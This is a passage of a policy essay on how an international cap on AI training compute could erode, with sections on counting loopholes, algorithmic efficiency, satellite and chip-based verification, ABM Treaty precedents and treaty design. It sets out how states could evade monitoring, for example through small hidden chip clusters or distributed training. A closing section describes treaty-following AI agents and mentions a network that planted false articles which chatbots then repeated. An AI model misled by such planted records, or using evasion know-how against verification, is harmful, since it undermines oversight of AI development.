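1. Some key terms of the agreement will be vague.
2. States will hold the means to apply their own readings of those terms.
3. They will be able to depart from the agreement in steps too small to provoke a response.
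4. The other parties will tolerate those steps.
5. Departures that the others tolerate will become the working rule.

If all five are true, the agreement will lose its practical effect while its text stays the same. The voluntary texts on AI are an easy case because they are full of phrases such as "where appropriate". A numerical cap, such as the limit of 10^24 operations in the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is a harder test.

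### A clear number and an unclear count

The first premise may hold even for a numerical cap, such as 10^24 operations. An inspector can add up operations, whereas UNCLOS leaves lawyers to argue over whether a rock can sustain "economic life". But the total depends on which operations count toward a model, and developers train in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and adjusts to the scores its answers receive. Developers also run existing models to generate synthetic training data for new ones.

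This problem has already come up. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) found in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that it was unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, counted towards that total.

Suppose that a treaty caps training at 10^24 operations per model, and that one party counts each stage separately.

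| Stage | Operations | The state's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.9 × 10^24 | This produced one model, below the cap |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.9 × 10^24 | This produced a second model, also below the cap |
| Synthetic-data generation | 0.7 × 10^24 | This only ran an existing model and trained nothing |
| Total | 2.5 × 10^24 | No single activity exceeded the cap |

The state has used 2.5 times the cap but declares that it has complied. Its argument about synthetic data is the best of the three. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference (running a trained model).

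The argument about reinforcement learning is weaker, and careful drafting can defeat it. The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer following the EU's guidelines counted its reinforcement learning and even the 32 extra chips that scored the model's answers. The 2025 draft treaty has a separate limit of 10^23 operations for training after pretraining (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The reinforcement learning in the example would exceed that limit ninefold. Calling it part of pretraining would not help, because the two stages together would then exceed the main cap.

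Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, is another loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in computation when a developer reuses a model in such ways. They also estimate that a developer who spends 100 to 1,000 times more computation than usual on running a model can often cut the computation needed to train it by a factor of about 100. A drafter can close only the loopholes that developers have already found, so a definition that covers every technique in use when the parties sign may miss the most important one two years later. The first premise is therefore probably true of the rules for counting, although it is false of the number.

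### How a cap weakens without a breach

Even if every party counted honestly, better algorithms and data would let developers do more with the same number of operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3, a much older model, but scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes this comparison and offers a guess that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

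Other estimates differ widely. The 2025 draft treaty assumes a factor of 3, close to the result of a study of 231 language models summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale and estimates a factor of about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, suggests that the factor might be 60.

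The next table applies these rates to the example. The middle columns show how many operations, in multiples of 10^24, a developer would have needed for an equally capable model when the cap took effect.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Honest count, after one year | Separate counting, after one year | Time for progress alone to match the 2.5-fold overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 5 | 16 months |
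| 3 times | 3 | 7.5 | 10 months |
| 6 times | 6 | 15 | 6 months |
| 10 times | 10 | 25 | 5 months |
| 60 times | 60 | 150 | 3 months |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a fully compliant developer could match a model ten times over the original cap within a year. The state that counts each stage separately would match one 25 times over the cap, but ordinary progress would contribute a factor of ten and the separate counting only 2.5.

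Progress might be slower under a cap than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that growth in computation may explain most of the measured gains, because some innovations help mainly in larger training runs. If so, a cap would remove much of what drives efficiency. Epoch AI calculates that the paper's results imply a gain of only about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10^23 operations, but those results come from experiments at least 100,000 times smaller. The draft treaty would also ban much of the research that produces these gains. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that such a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

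This weakening differs from what happened at Scarborough Shoal because the cap would keep its practical effect in the strict sense. It would still make every developer stop at 10^24 operations, but it would protect people less and less. The closest maritime parallel is the effect of melting Arctic ice on Russia's powers under Article 234. Other parties would have nothing to protest about and could restore the cap's protection only by lowering it.

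### Regulators, companies and data centres

The second premise is easier to satisfy for AI than it was at sea. China needed long-range patrol ships to impose its reading of UNCLOS on other countries' crews. A government that reads a compute cap generously doesn't have to impose that reading on anyone, so it needs only a domestic agency that accepts a company's accounts. The agency's decision would also carry more legal weight than the company's conduct, because when a regulator rules that three stages count separately, it is applying the treaty on the state's behalf.

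State-backed companies would make responsibility harder to establish. If such a company exceeded the cap, its government could call the training run the company's own mistake and still use the model, much as a government can pass off its maritime militia as a fishing fleet. Other governments would then have to show both that the run exceeded the cap and who ordered it.

National-security exceptions could hide more in an AI agreement than they do at sea. A navy may be exempt from UNCLOS courts, but other states can still see its ships, whereas an exemption for military data centres would hide the conduct itself. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may refuse to open such sites to chip tracking, and that even an honest state could not then prove to its rivals that it has no secret computing power. Barnett co-wrote the 2025 draft treaty, so he has no obvious reason to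 exaggerate this difficulty. The Council of Europe's AI convention already has a national-security exception, even though it requires much less of governments than a cap on training would.

Data centres resemble artificial islands in that they are expensive and their owners will resist giving them up, but they are built much faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a frontier facility that took about four months to build, whereas 20 years passed between the first huts on Mischief Reef and the dredging that turned it into a base. A state also normally builds a data centre lawfully on its own territory, so building one takes nothing from anyone. A data centre is easy to neutralise if the owner admits inspectors, who can watch somebody disconnect the power.

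The trained model is much harder to undo. Barnett notes that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, so a state could not convince its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The first huts on Mischief Reef could have been pulled down, but rivals may have no way to remove a model that a government has copied.

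The best objection to the second premise is that states depend on foreign suppliers for the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors, that only three companies produce the fast memory they need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. China could build patrol ships in its own yards, but no country can easily replace this supply chain. If the suppliers' governments acted together, they could prevent further expansion by a state that misread the cap.

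That would not disable the chips a state already owns, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million. The pressure might work well against a small country, but the United States and China, whose readings of the treaty would matter most, are the hardest to cut off. The United States is one of the governments that would have to apply the pressure, and China makes some advanced chips of its own.

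### What inspectors could see

Training runs come in any size, so a state could exceed a cap by 10 per cent one year and 20 per cent the next. This would follow the small-steps pattern of Mischief Reef, except that everyone could see the huts there. Whether others could detect a training run depends mainly on the size of the facility.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find an undeclared data centre. The table combines their findings with a rough calculation of how long each facility would need to reach two possible caps. Sizes are in H100 chips, again assumed to perform 10^15 operations a second each.

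| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Power use of 10 megawatts and unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | 317 years | Fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

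Satellites find most facilities with at least 10,000 chips. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these results apply only when nobody tries to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if they were deliberately concealed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that satellite images are unlikely to reveal whether a data centre is used for AI at all.

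Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre's demand is high and nearly constant day and night, but so is the demand of some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The load from 100 chips is hard to distinguish from that of millions of medium-sized businesses.

A strict cap is therefore harder to police than a loose one. Two other proposals would set the limit at 10^27 operations, which nobody could reach in a reasonable time without a site that satellites can probably find. A container of 100 chips would be enough to reach 10^24. At the 2025 price of about 500,000 dollars for 16 chips, those 100 chips would cost roughly 3 million dollars.

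Sales records help narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to their owners. Other evidence would probably account for most of the rest, leaving about a million with no known owner. But knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. A cheat could also spread one training run over many small sites. The draft treaty leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored, and a hundred of them have the capacity of a 1,600-chip data centre. Slow connections between sites still waste some of that capacity, but Barnett lists better methods for training across sites among the main threats to any cap.

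Inside a data centre that a state has declared, inspectors could learn much more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what its chips are doing:

- security features built into the chips, which could record what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with rerunning part of the declared work;
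- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

The three technical methods could eventually give precise answers, but a determined state could probably get around them until engineers solve many problems. The other three are available now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal workforce. Baker and colleagues study only uses of thousands of chips for several months, enough for roughly 10^25 operations or more. Research on monitoring declared sites often leaves out hidden ones, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) does.

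Research is the hardest activity to detect. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But researchers need larger experiments to learn which ideas still work at scale. There are also probably only tens of thousands of people who could contribute, so agencies could watch many of them. Watching people will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because software is easier to copy and hide.

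All this supports the third premise. A hundredfold leap requires a facility that others can probably find, while a party can go slightly over a low cap almost invisibly. But hidden steps cannot win acceptance or change what the agreement means, so a state that trains in a container is cheating. A state has to act openly to turn its conduct into an accepted reading, as in the counting example, where it declares every operation and disputes only how to add them up.

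### Whether rivals would let it pass

The Philippines tolerated the huts on Mischief Reef because removing them would have meant confronting a much stronger neighbour over a reef of little value. Governments that negotiate a cap on AI training would have more to fear, and may police each other far more strictly than coastal states do if they believe that a rival's model could destroy or dominate them.

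*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this view for superintelligence. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A race would then expose each state to pre-emptive attack, loss of control over its own system and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Each state would therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected the other to do so. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

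In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other state is complying, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. Inspections could be very unreliable and still give both states enough confidence to comply.

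Although the numbers are invented, they also show a weakness in the view that fear makes states strict. A state that would stay in the agreement with only a one-in-nine chance that its rival complies is unlikely to leave because the rival counts synthetic data in a self-serving way. The more valuable mutual restraint is, the more small departures a state should accept to keep it. So although fear of catastrophe makes large violations much less likely, it can make states more willing to tolerate small ones.

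A government could respond without leaving the agreement, and AI differs from the sea in ways that favour the objector. UNCLOS has 172 parties that share the right of passage, so each can hope that another will defend it, whereas only two states lead in frontier AI and neither can rely on another to object. The injured party can also respond in kind. If China's regulator let companies count each stage separately, the American regulator could do the same the next day, but the Philippines has no Chinese fishing ground to close. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point, that when one side is caught cheating, the other can abandon its own limits at once.

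Answering a violation with the same violation is a good deterrent if the first state expects that response and dislikes the result. If both governments would rather train larger models, the response removes the limit for both. States might instead threaten to damage each other's projects, an arrangement that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as possible even without a formal treaty. But like a coast guard that must either ram a ship or retreat, a government would find it hard to justify sabotage over a disputed calculation.

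Governments would also struggle to say which step was dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with a definite cap, set at 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. When experts disagree that much, a government that objects to a run of 2.5 × 10^24 cannot show that this run is the dangerous one. But Barnett argues that governments should be conservative precisely because nobody would recognise the point of no return. A government that accepts his reasoning would resist even the first small step, as the Philippine military did when it treated a raft as a possible base.

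Arms control gives some reason to doubt that governments would be so strict. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Governments may also accept weak inspection from the start. Katzke and Futerman discuss research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms-control treaties are rare mainly because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal other military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence projects, which states could keep separate from other computing. But it would be a serious problem if the same data centre trained a model and served the armed forces.

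A state that departs from an AI agreement would have the advantage of time. Mexico's protests over the Chamizal tract had decades to take effect, but a facility with 10,000 chips could finish the disputed training run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations in about three days, before most foreign ministries had drafted a protest. The protest would still prevent the conduct from becoming an agreed interpretation of the treaty, but it would not remove the model.

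### From tolerance to working rule

At sea, tolerated conduct became law when many states could use the same right and those able to resist lost little. A generous way of counting operations, such as separate counting, could meet both conditions. Every party with a large AI company could adopt it and gain something, as coastal states did from Iceland's fishing limits. States without such companies would share the risk and gain little, but they would have few means of resisting. Separate counting therefore looks more like the claims to the continental shelf, which became law, than like China's nine-dash line, which did not.

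Erosion would also take less time. If the agreement had only two parties and both counted toward the cap in the same way, they would soon establish a shared practice. In a larger coalition, one member could prevent this by continuing to object, but developers in the two leading countries might still follow the generous rule. The cap would then lose part of its practical effect, even though a court, if the treaty provided for one, might uphold the stricter reading.

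The fifth premise is weaker for the maritime cases that depended on physical control. China physically controls Scarborough Shoal, but a training cap gives a state nothing similar to control. A company that exceeds the cap once gains no right to do so again, and inspectors can apply the ordinary count to the next training run without having to remove anyone.

Yet a single run can have lasting results. A state that trains a model capable of AI research can use it to find more efficient methods, which would make smaller runs more powerful and the cap less useful. Barnett regards the creation of dangerous models and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, but a refusal to accept inspections as reversible. An AI agreement could therefore fail before any departure from it had become normal. The legal changes at sea took from 12 years, for the continental shelf, to several decades.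 Even if efficiency only tripled each year, after 12 years a training run within a fixed cap could match one that would originally have needed more than 100,000 times as much computing power.

### Cheating in secret and leaving in the open

These differences suggest that a strict cap may be more likely to fail through secret training than through slow erosion. Training a model in secret is much easier than secretly occupying a reef. A state that stretches a definition has to reveal at least part of what it does, because it wants others to accept its reading. Secrecy is more attractive to a state that expects a decisive advantage from a better model. Small secret runs are the hardest to find, and gains in efficiency make each of them more valuable.

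A major power could also withdraw. It would not have to give up a package of other rights, as a state leaving UNCLOS would, and no customary rule would still bind it to a cap on training. Finke assumes that great powers would have little material reason to comply and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. He expects them to insist on a right to leave, as most states do in arms-control treaties, and recommends a notice period of only four months. A longer one might leave members unable to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly caught up.

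Even an openly announced withdrawal can lead to a long legal dispute. North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Finke reports that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. A party to an AI treaty with no exit clause might invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, a narrow ground for withdrawal under the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be an outsider having a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

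Which route a government takes will depend on how much it values its rivals' restraint. The United States leads China by about seven months, according to the trend Finke uses. If the leading country believed its advantage was about to become permanent, it would have little reason to spend years building acceptance for a new way to count synthetic data. If it still feared a race, it would have a strong reason to stay in the agreement, because withdrawal would end its rivals' restraint. It would have a weaker reason to comply exactly, because exceeding a limit slightly might not end that restraint. Disputes over counting are most likely in this case.

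A government that left an AI agreement could act much faster than one that left UNCLOS. Four months after the cap stopped binding the government, a single data centre with 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations, 100 times the old limit.

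## Treaty terms that make quiet change harder

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to test weapons that the treaty had always seemed to forbid. Nobody had built the weapons yet, so the dispute is the closest precedent in arms control for an argument over future AI. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles, because a good defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, according to a summary by the nuclear security organisation NTI. But in 1983 President Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative to research missile shields that might use lasers in space.

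### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

The dispute was about whether Article V covered technologies that did not exist in 1972. Article II described an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Statement D of a side document, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), provided that if anyone created systems "based on other physical principles", specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion" and agreement between the two governments.

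On the traditional or "narrow" reading, the list in Article II only gave examples current at the time. Article V therefore banned space-based lasers as well as space-based missiles, and Statement D confirmed that neither side could deploy even a fixed land-based laser until both had agreed on limits. On the "broad" reading, the list was the full definition, so Article V did not cover lasers. Only Statement D applied to them, and it restricted their deployment but not their development or testing.

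The broad reading had some basis. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) defended it by arguing that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future technologies. That argument is weak, because on the narrow reading the statement still explained what would happen to fixed land-based lasers. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave better arguments in a memorandum also titled *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, written the day after the announcement. He reported that Soviet negotiators had resisted strict controls on futuristic systems. Both governments also accepted that the word "create" could include development and testing.

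But Nitze warned that the new reading could hurt the United States, which was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviet Union defended the radar by citing the literal words of another agreed statement, which exempted radars for tracking objects in space. If the United States began to read single sentences in isolation, it would find it harder to object when the Soviet Union did the same.

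### How the broad reading failed

The Soviet government rejected the new reading. So did many European allies and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Within a week Reagan signed a directive, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), which called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the research programme within the narrow one. That limit changed at least one test. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complains that Delta 181 was designed as an interception and then "redesigned to miss".

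The Senate had approved the treaty in 1972 after officials explained what it meant. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, first claimed that those explanations supported the broad reading. *The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, reports that Sofaer later blamed "young lawyers" on his staff for errors in the research behind that claim. He argued instead, by their account, that a president could disregard much of what an earlier administration had told the Senate. Biden and Ritch both fought this doctrine, so their account is partisan, but it quotes Sofaer conceding the mistake at a hearing.

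In 1987 Congress blocked money for any test that only the broad reading would allow. The following year the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval, based on the text and on officials' authoritative statements. The United States could not adopt a different reading without the Senate's consent or a new statute. The Senate later affirmed that the same principles apply to all treaties (Congressional Record, 1998).

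In a letter published by the Reagan Library (1988), Reagan reasonably objected that the condition could give a treaty one meaning in international law and another in American law. The condition makes sudden reinterpretation harder, but it also slows sensible updates that both governments want, and it binds only the United States.

In July 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (Malamud, 1993) quotes a letter to the Senate stating that the treaty's ban applied "without regard to the technology utilized". The United States left the treaty openly in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade.

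Two features of the case would not carry over easily to AI. The treaty had only two original parties, so a Soviet objection alone was enough to prevent an agreed reinterpretation. Congress could also refuse to pay for the tests, whereas China has no legislature that could restrain its leaders in this way.

### Definitions and lists

Drafters can settle some disputes in advance by recording what they mean. The heads of both delegations initialled the ABM Treaty's agreed statements. In January 1972 the Americans asked whether the Soviet side shared their view that the ban on mobile systems covered all launchers and radars that were not fixed, and the Soviet delegation confirmed in April that it did. The American explanation of when a missile counted as "tested in an ABM mode" was less useful because the Soviet delegation had not agreed to it.

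Numerical limits help, but exceptions can undo them. The agreed statements barred phased-array radars whose power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded 3 million. Krasnoyarsk exceeded that limit, but the exemption for space tracking depended on the radar's purpose, which outsiders could not measure. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation only in 1989.

The treaty set no numerical limits for space weapons. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the treaty, agree that the real question was what counted as a "component". The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had suggested a separate threshold for each technology, such as pulsed lasers.

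The 2025 draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues defines its terms more fully. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as training. If a developer uses a number format that makes the count of operations look smaller, the draft applies whichever of two counting methods gives the higher total. To deal with the problem that Statement D left open, the draft allows training runs above 10^22 operations to use only techniques on an approved list, so any new method is forbidden until the treaty's technical body accepts it. But developers would have an incentive to present new methods as minor variants of approved ones, and the list would not apply to smaller runs.

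### Standing bodies and treaty meetings

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which the two governments could discuss compliance in private. The commission could clarify the treaty only if both governments agreed. The Reagan administration instead announced its new interpretation of the treaty on a Sunday television programme.

The Clinton administration did use the commission, because it wanted to separate defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit, from the defences it did limit. Its *Presidential Decisions on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Theater Ballistic Missile Defenses* said that the proposed clarification should let the American programme "go forward as currently designed". Washington was therefore asking for a definition that fitted weapons it already planned.

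The talks lasted until 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would be exempt from the treaty if nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, each country would still judge for itself whether it was complying. The agreements never entered into force because the United States did not ratify them.

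Larger treaties can use meetings of all the parties to agree on what the text means. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making and keeping biological weapons, but its first article does not mention using them. In 1996 its review conference declared that use would also violate that article. The parties call such decisions "additional agreements", which can carry full weight in interpretation because the parties adopt them by consensus. But consensus also lets one government block a decision. In 2001 the parties suspended their conference without a declaration after a last-minute American proposal to end talks on verification.

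Voting avoids deadlock, but the interpretations it produces carry less legal weight. The International Whaling Commission passed many resolutions on scientific whaling that Japan did not support. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat them as an agreement between the parties on what the whaling convention meant, although it ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme on other grounds.

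The draft AI treaty would settle disputes much faster than these bodies. A government accused of a breach would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for clarification. The Executive Council could then find a violation. But the council's proactive decisions need consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore block a finding against itself unless the rules barred the accused from voting.

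### Courts that a state cannot avoid

UNCLOS lets governments exclude military activities and several other subjects from its courts. A treaty on AI could give a tribunal jurisdiction over every dispute about its terms, as the World Trade Organization (WTO) does for trade. Under WTO rules, members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser cannot reject it alone. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, but the United States blocked new appointments to that body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it.

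An AI treaty could reduce this danger by naming reserve judges whom no single party can block. Even so, a data centre might finish a disputed training run in three days, before the judges could rule. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI systems might apply treaties, suggests that a tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases. For example, before any government has a finished model to defend, the tribunal could decide whether synthetic data counts towards a cap. But it could only rule in advance on evasions that somebody had thought of, and the United States and China may not accept its jurisdiction.

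### Notice and silence

Under general international law, governments can dispute whether one that stayed silent should have reacted. A treaty can remove much of this doubt if it requires a party to notify the others before applying a new interpretation, sets a deadline for replies and specifies what silence means.

Drafters have to choose carefully whether a government's silence counts as consent to a change. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government has 90 days to object to new rules, or they bind it. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales lawfully under the convention. The procedure let members adopt the ban without unanimous consent, but it also exempted one of the countries that most wanted to hunt. If the same procedure applied to proposals that loosen an AI limit, a small government that missed the deadline could lose protection without noticing.

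The draft AI treaty uses the safer default for individual training runs. A government must give the technical body advance notice of any run above 10^22 operations in its jurisdiction, including runs by private companies, and provide the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. The run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. A state therefore could not claim that its rivals' silence meant they had accepted a new way of counting operations. But inspectors from either country could delay a harmless project for reasons unrelated to safety.

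The parties could also agree that their conduct will change the treaty's meaning only if they confirm the change in writing. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that states may adopt their own rules of interpretation, because the Vienna Convention's rules are only defaults. Such a clause would help prevent gradual changes in meaning, but it would not stop the parties from jointly ignoring a limit.

### Penalties for small breaches

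Governments hesitate to respond to small breaches partly because they have to choose a response each time. The draft AI treaty lists possible responses, from extra monitoring to attacks on data centres, but does not specify which applies to which breach. A government that wanted to punish a minor overrun would therefore have to start a debate about which response was proportionate.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a fixed penalty. A country that exceeded its emissions target for the first period had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next one. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing and so avoided the penalty.

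A similar penalty would hardly affect AI training. Suppose that a state with 10,000 chips trains a model with 2.5 × 10^24 operations when the cap is 10^24, as in the counting example. Giving up the excess plus 30 per cent would idle the chips for about 54 hours. A penalty of 100 times the excess would idle them for nearly six months. A government might take that seriously, or it might leave the treaty, as Canada did. An automatic penalty therefore works best where a state values membership much more than one extra model.

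### Who may change the limits

Fixed terms become outdated. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited ships by weight and gun size. Navies built cruisers up to the limits, and some secretly exceeded them. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists argued that the ABM Treaty "needs and deserves periodic updating" because missile-defence technology kept changing. A cap on AI training would need updating even sooner. But a body that can update a definition can also loosen it, and the states and companies it regulates will try to influence it.

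The draft AI treaty separates technical definitions from the treaty's purposes. *Article XIV*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers another version of this idea but distributes power very differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, belong to the institute behind the draft.

| Decision | 2025 draft treaty | Version on the book's website |
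|---|---|---|
| Changing definitions and methods | Technical body, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it | Technical secretariat, with a majority of the Executive Council |
| Changing the treaty's purposes | Amendment by consensus of the Executive Council | Amendment that all parties accept |
| Role of parties outside the council | They may recommend amendments | They can block amendments, but must reject one within 90 days if the council has endorsed it |

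Scher and colleagues argue that consensus makes their draft resistant to short-term pressure to relax its limits. That is true if only one of the two leading countries wants to relax them, but if both do, they can raise the cap together, and the other parties have no vote. The book's version protects those parties better against a change of purpose, but a majority of its council could still use definitions to make the treaty ineffective.

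Two clauses of the draft are especially open to capture. The Director-General may change the cap at once, for up to 30 days, if inaction "poses a security risk". The clause does not require such changes to make the rules stricter, so a government could argue that the risk comes from falling behind a non-member and that the cap must rise. The technical body may also permit larger training runs for activities the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them, so the Director-General would find it hard to refuse a request that both Washington and Beijing supported.

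Making limits easier to tighten than to loosen would reduce this danger. The technical body could tighten a limit quickly on its own, while loosening one would require a published reason, a waiting period and the consent of a wider group of parties. States would be less willing to join such a treaty, since a mistaken restriction would be difficult to undo.

### When a limit should be relaxed

A government that sees no lawful way to end a treaty limit has more reason to stretch the limit's wording. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that defined when its goal would be achieved and the whole treaty would end. Most only let individual states leave. He compares several conditions under which the parties to an AI treaty might raise a training cap. A condition is accurate if it reflects whether the danger has fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell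 when the parties have met it. The ratings in the table are Finke's.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers prepare in advance to expand on that date |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Opponents of relaxation stage an incident, or supporters hide one |
| A joint international AI project exists | Medium | High | A state whose participation is essential refuses to join |
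| Safety research and public preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Governments appoint experts who will give the answer they want |

The condition that best tracks the danger is harder to verify than a date, and companies would work hard to satisfy its wording even if that defeated its purpose. Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

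This gives negotiators time to learn, but it favours any government that wants the cap to disappear. That government could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the treaty expire without breaching it. If the cap instead continued until the parties agreed on conditions, it would favour governments that never want to relax it, and the others would be more tempted to cheat or withdraw. Under Finke's version, everyone can at least see that the limit has ended, and when.

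### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build treaty compliance into their AI agents. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. For example, an agent running a data centre would not start a training run above the cap, even if a minister ordered it to. If other governments could verify that the agents behaved this way, they would have less need to monitor every instruction.

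The agent would still have to decide what the treaty means. The article distinguishes the best interpretation, which a neutral judge would reach, from a merely defensible one that suits the government deploying the agent. States are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their interests wherever the law is unclear. An American agent and a Chinese one might then both follow the treaty faithfully but count operations differently. Statement D would have been a good test for such agents, since able lawyers defended opposite readings of it.

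A government could also create false records of agreed practice to mislead agents, which must consider how the parties have applied a treaty. The article describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots, and tests in which leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least a third of the time. Limiting agents to an authenticated archive would help, provided the parties agreed on what to put in it.

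The agents' decisions could also become evidence of what a treaty means. The article suggests that each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year, which could stabilise the treaty's meaning if they counted as state practice. The same record could help a state whose agents all lean slightly in its favour, because the state would soon have a long history of consistent conduct. The other parties would still have to notice the pattern and accept it.

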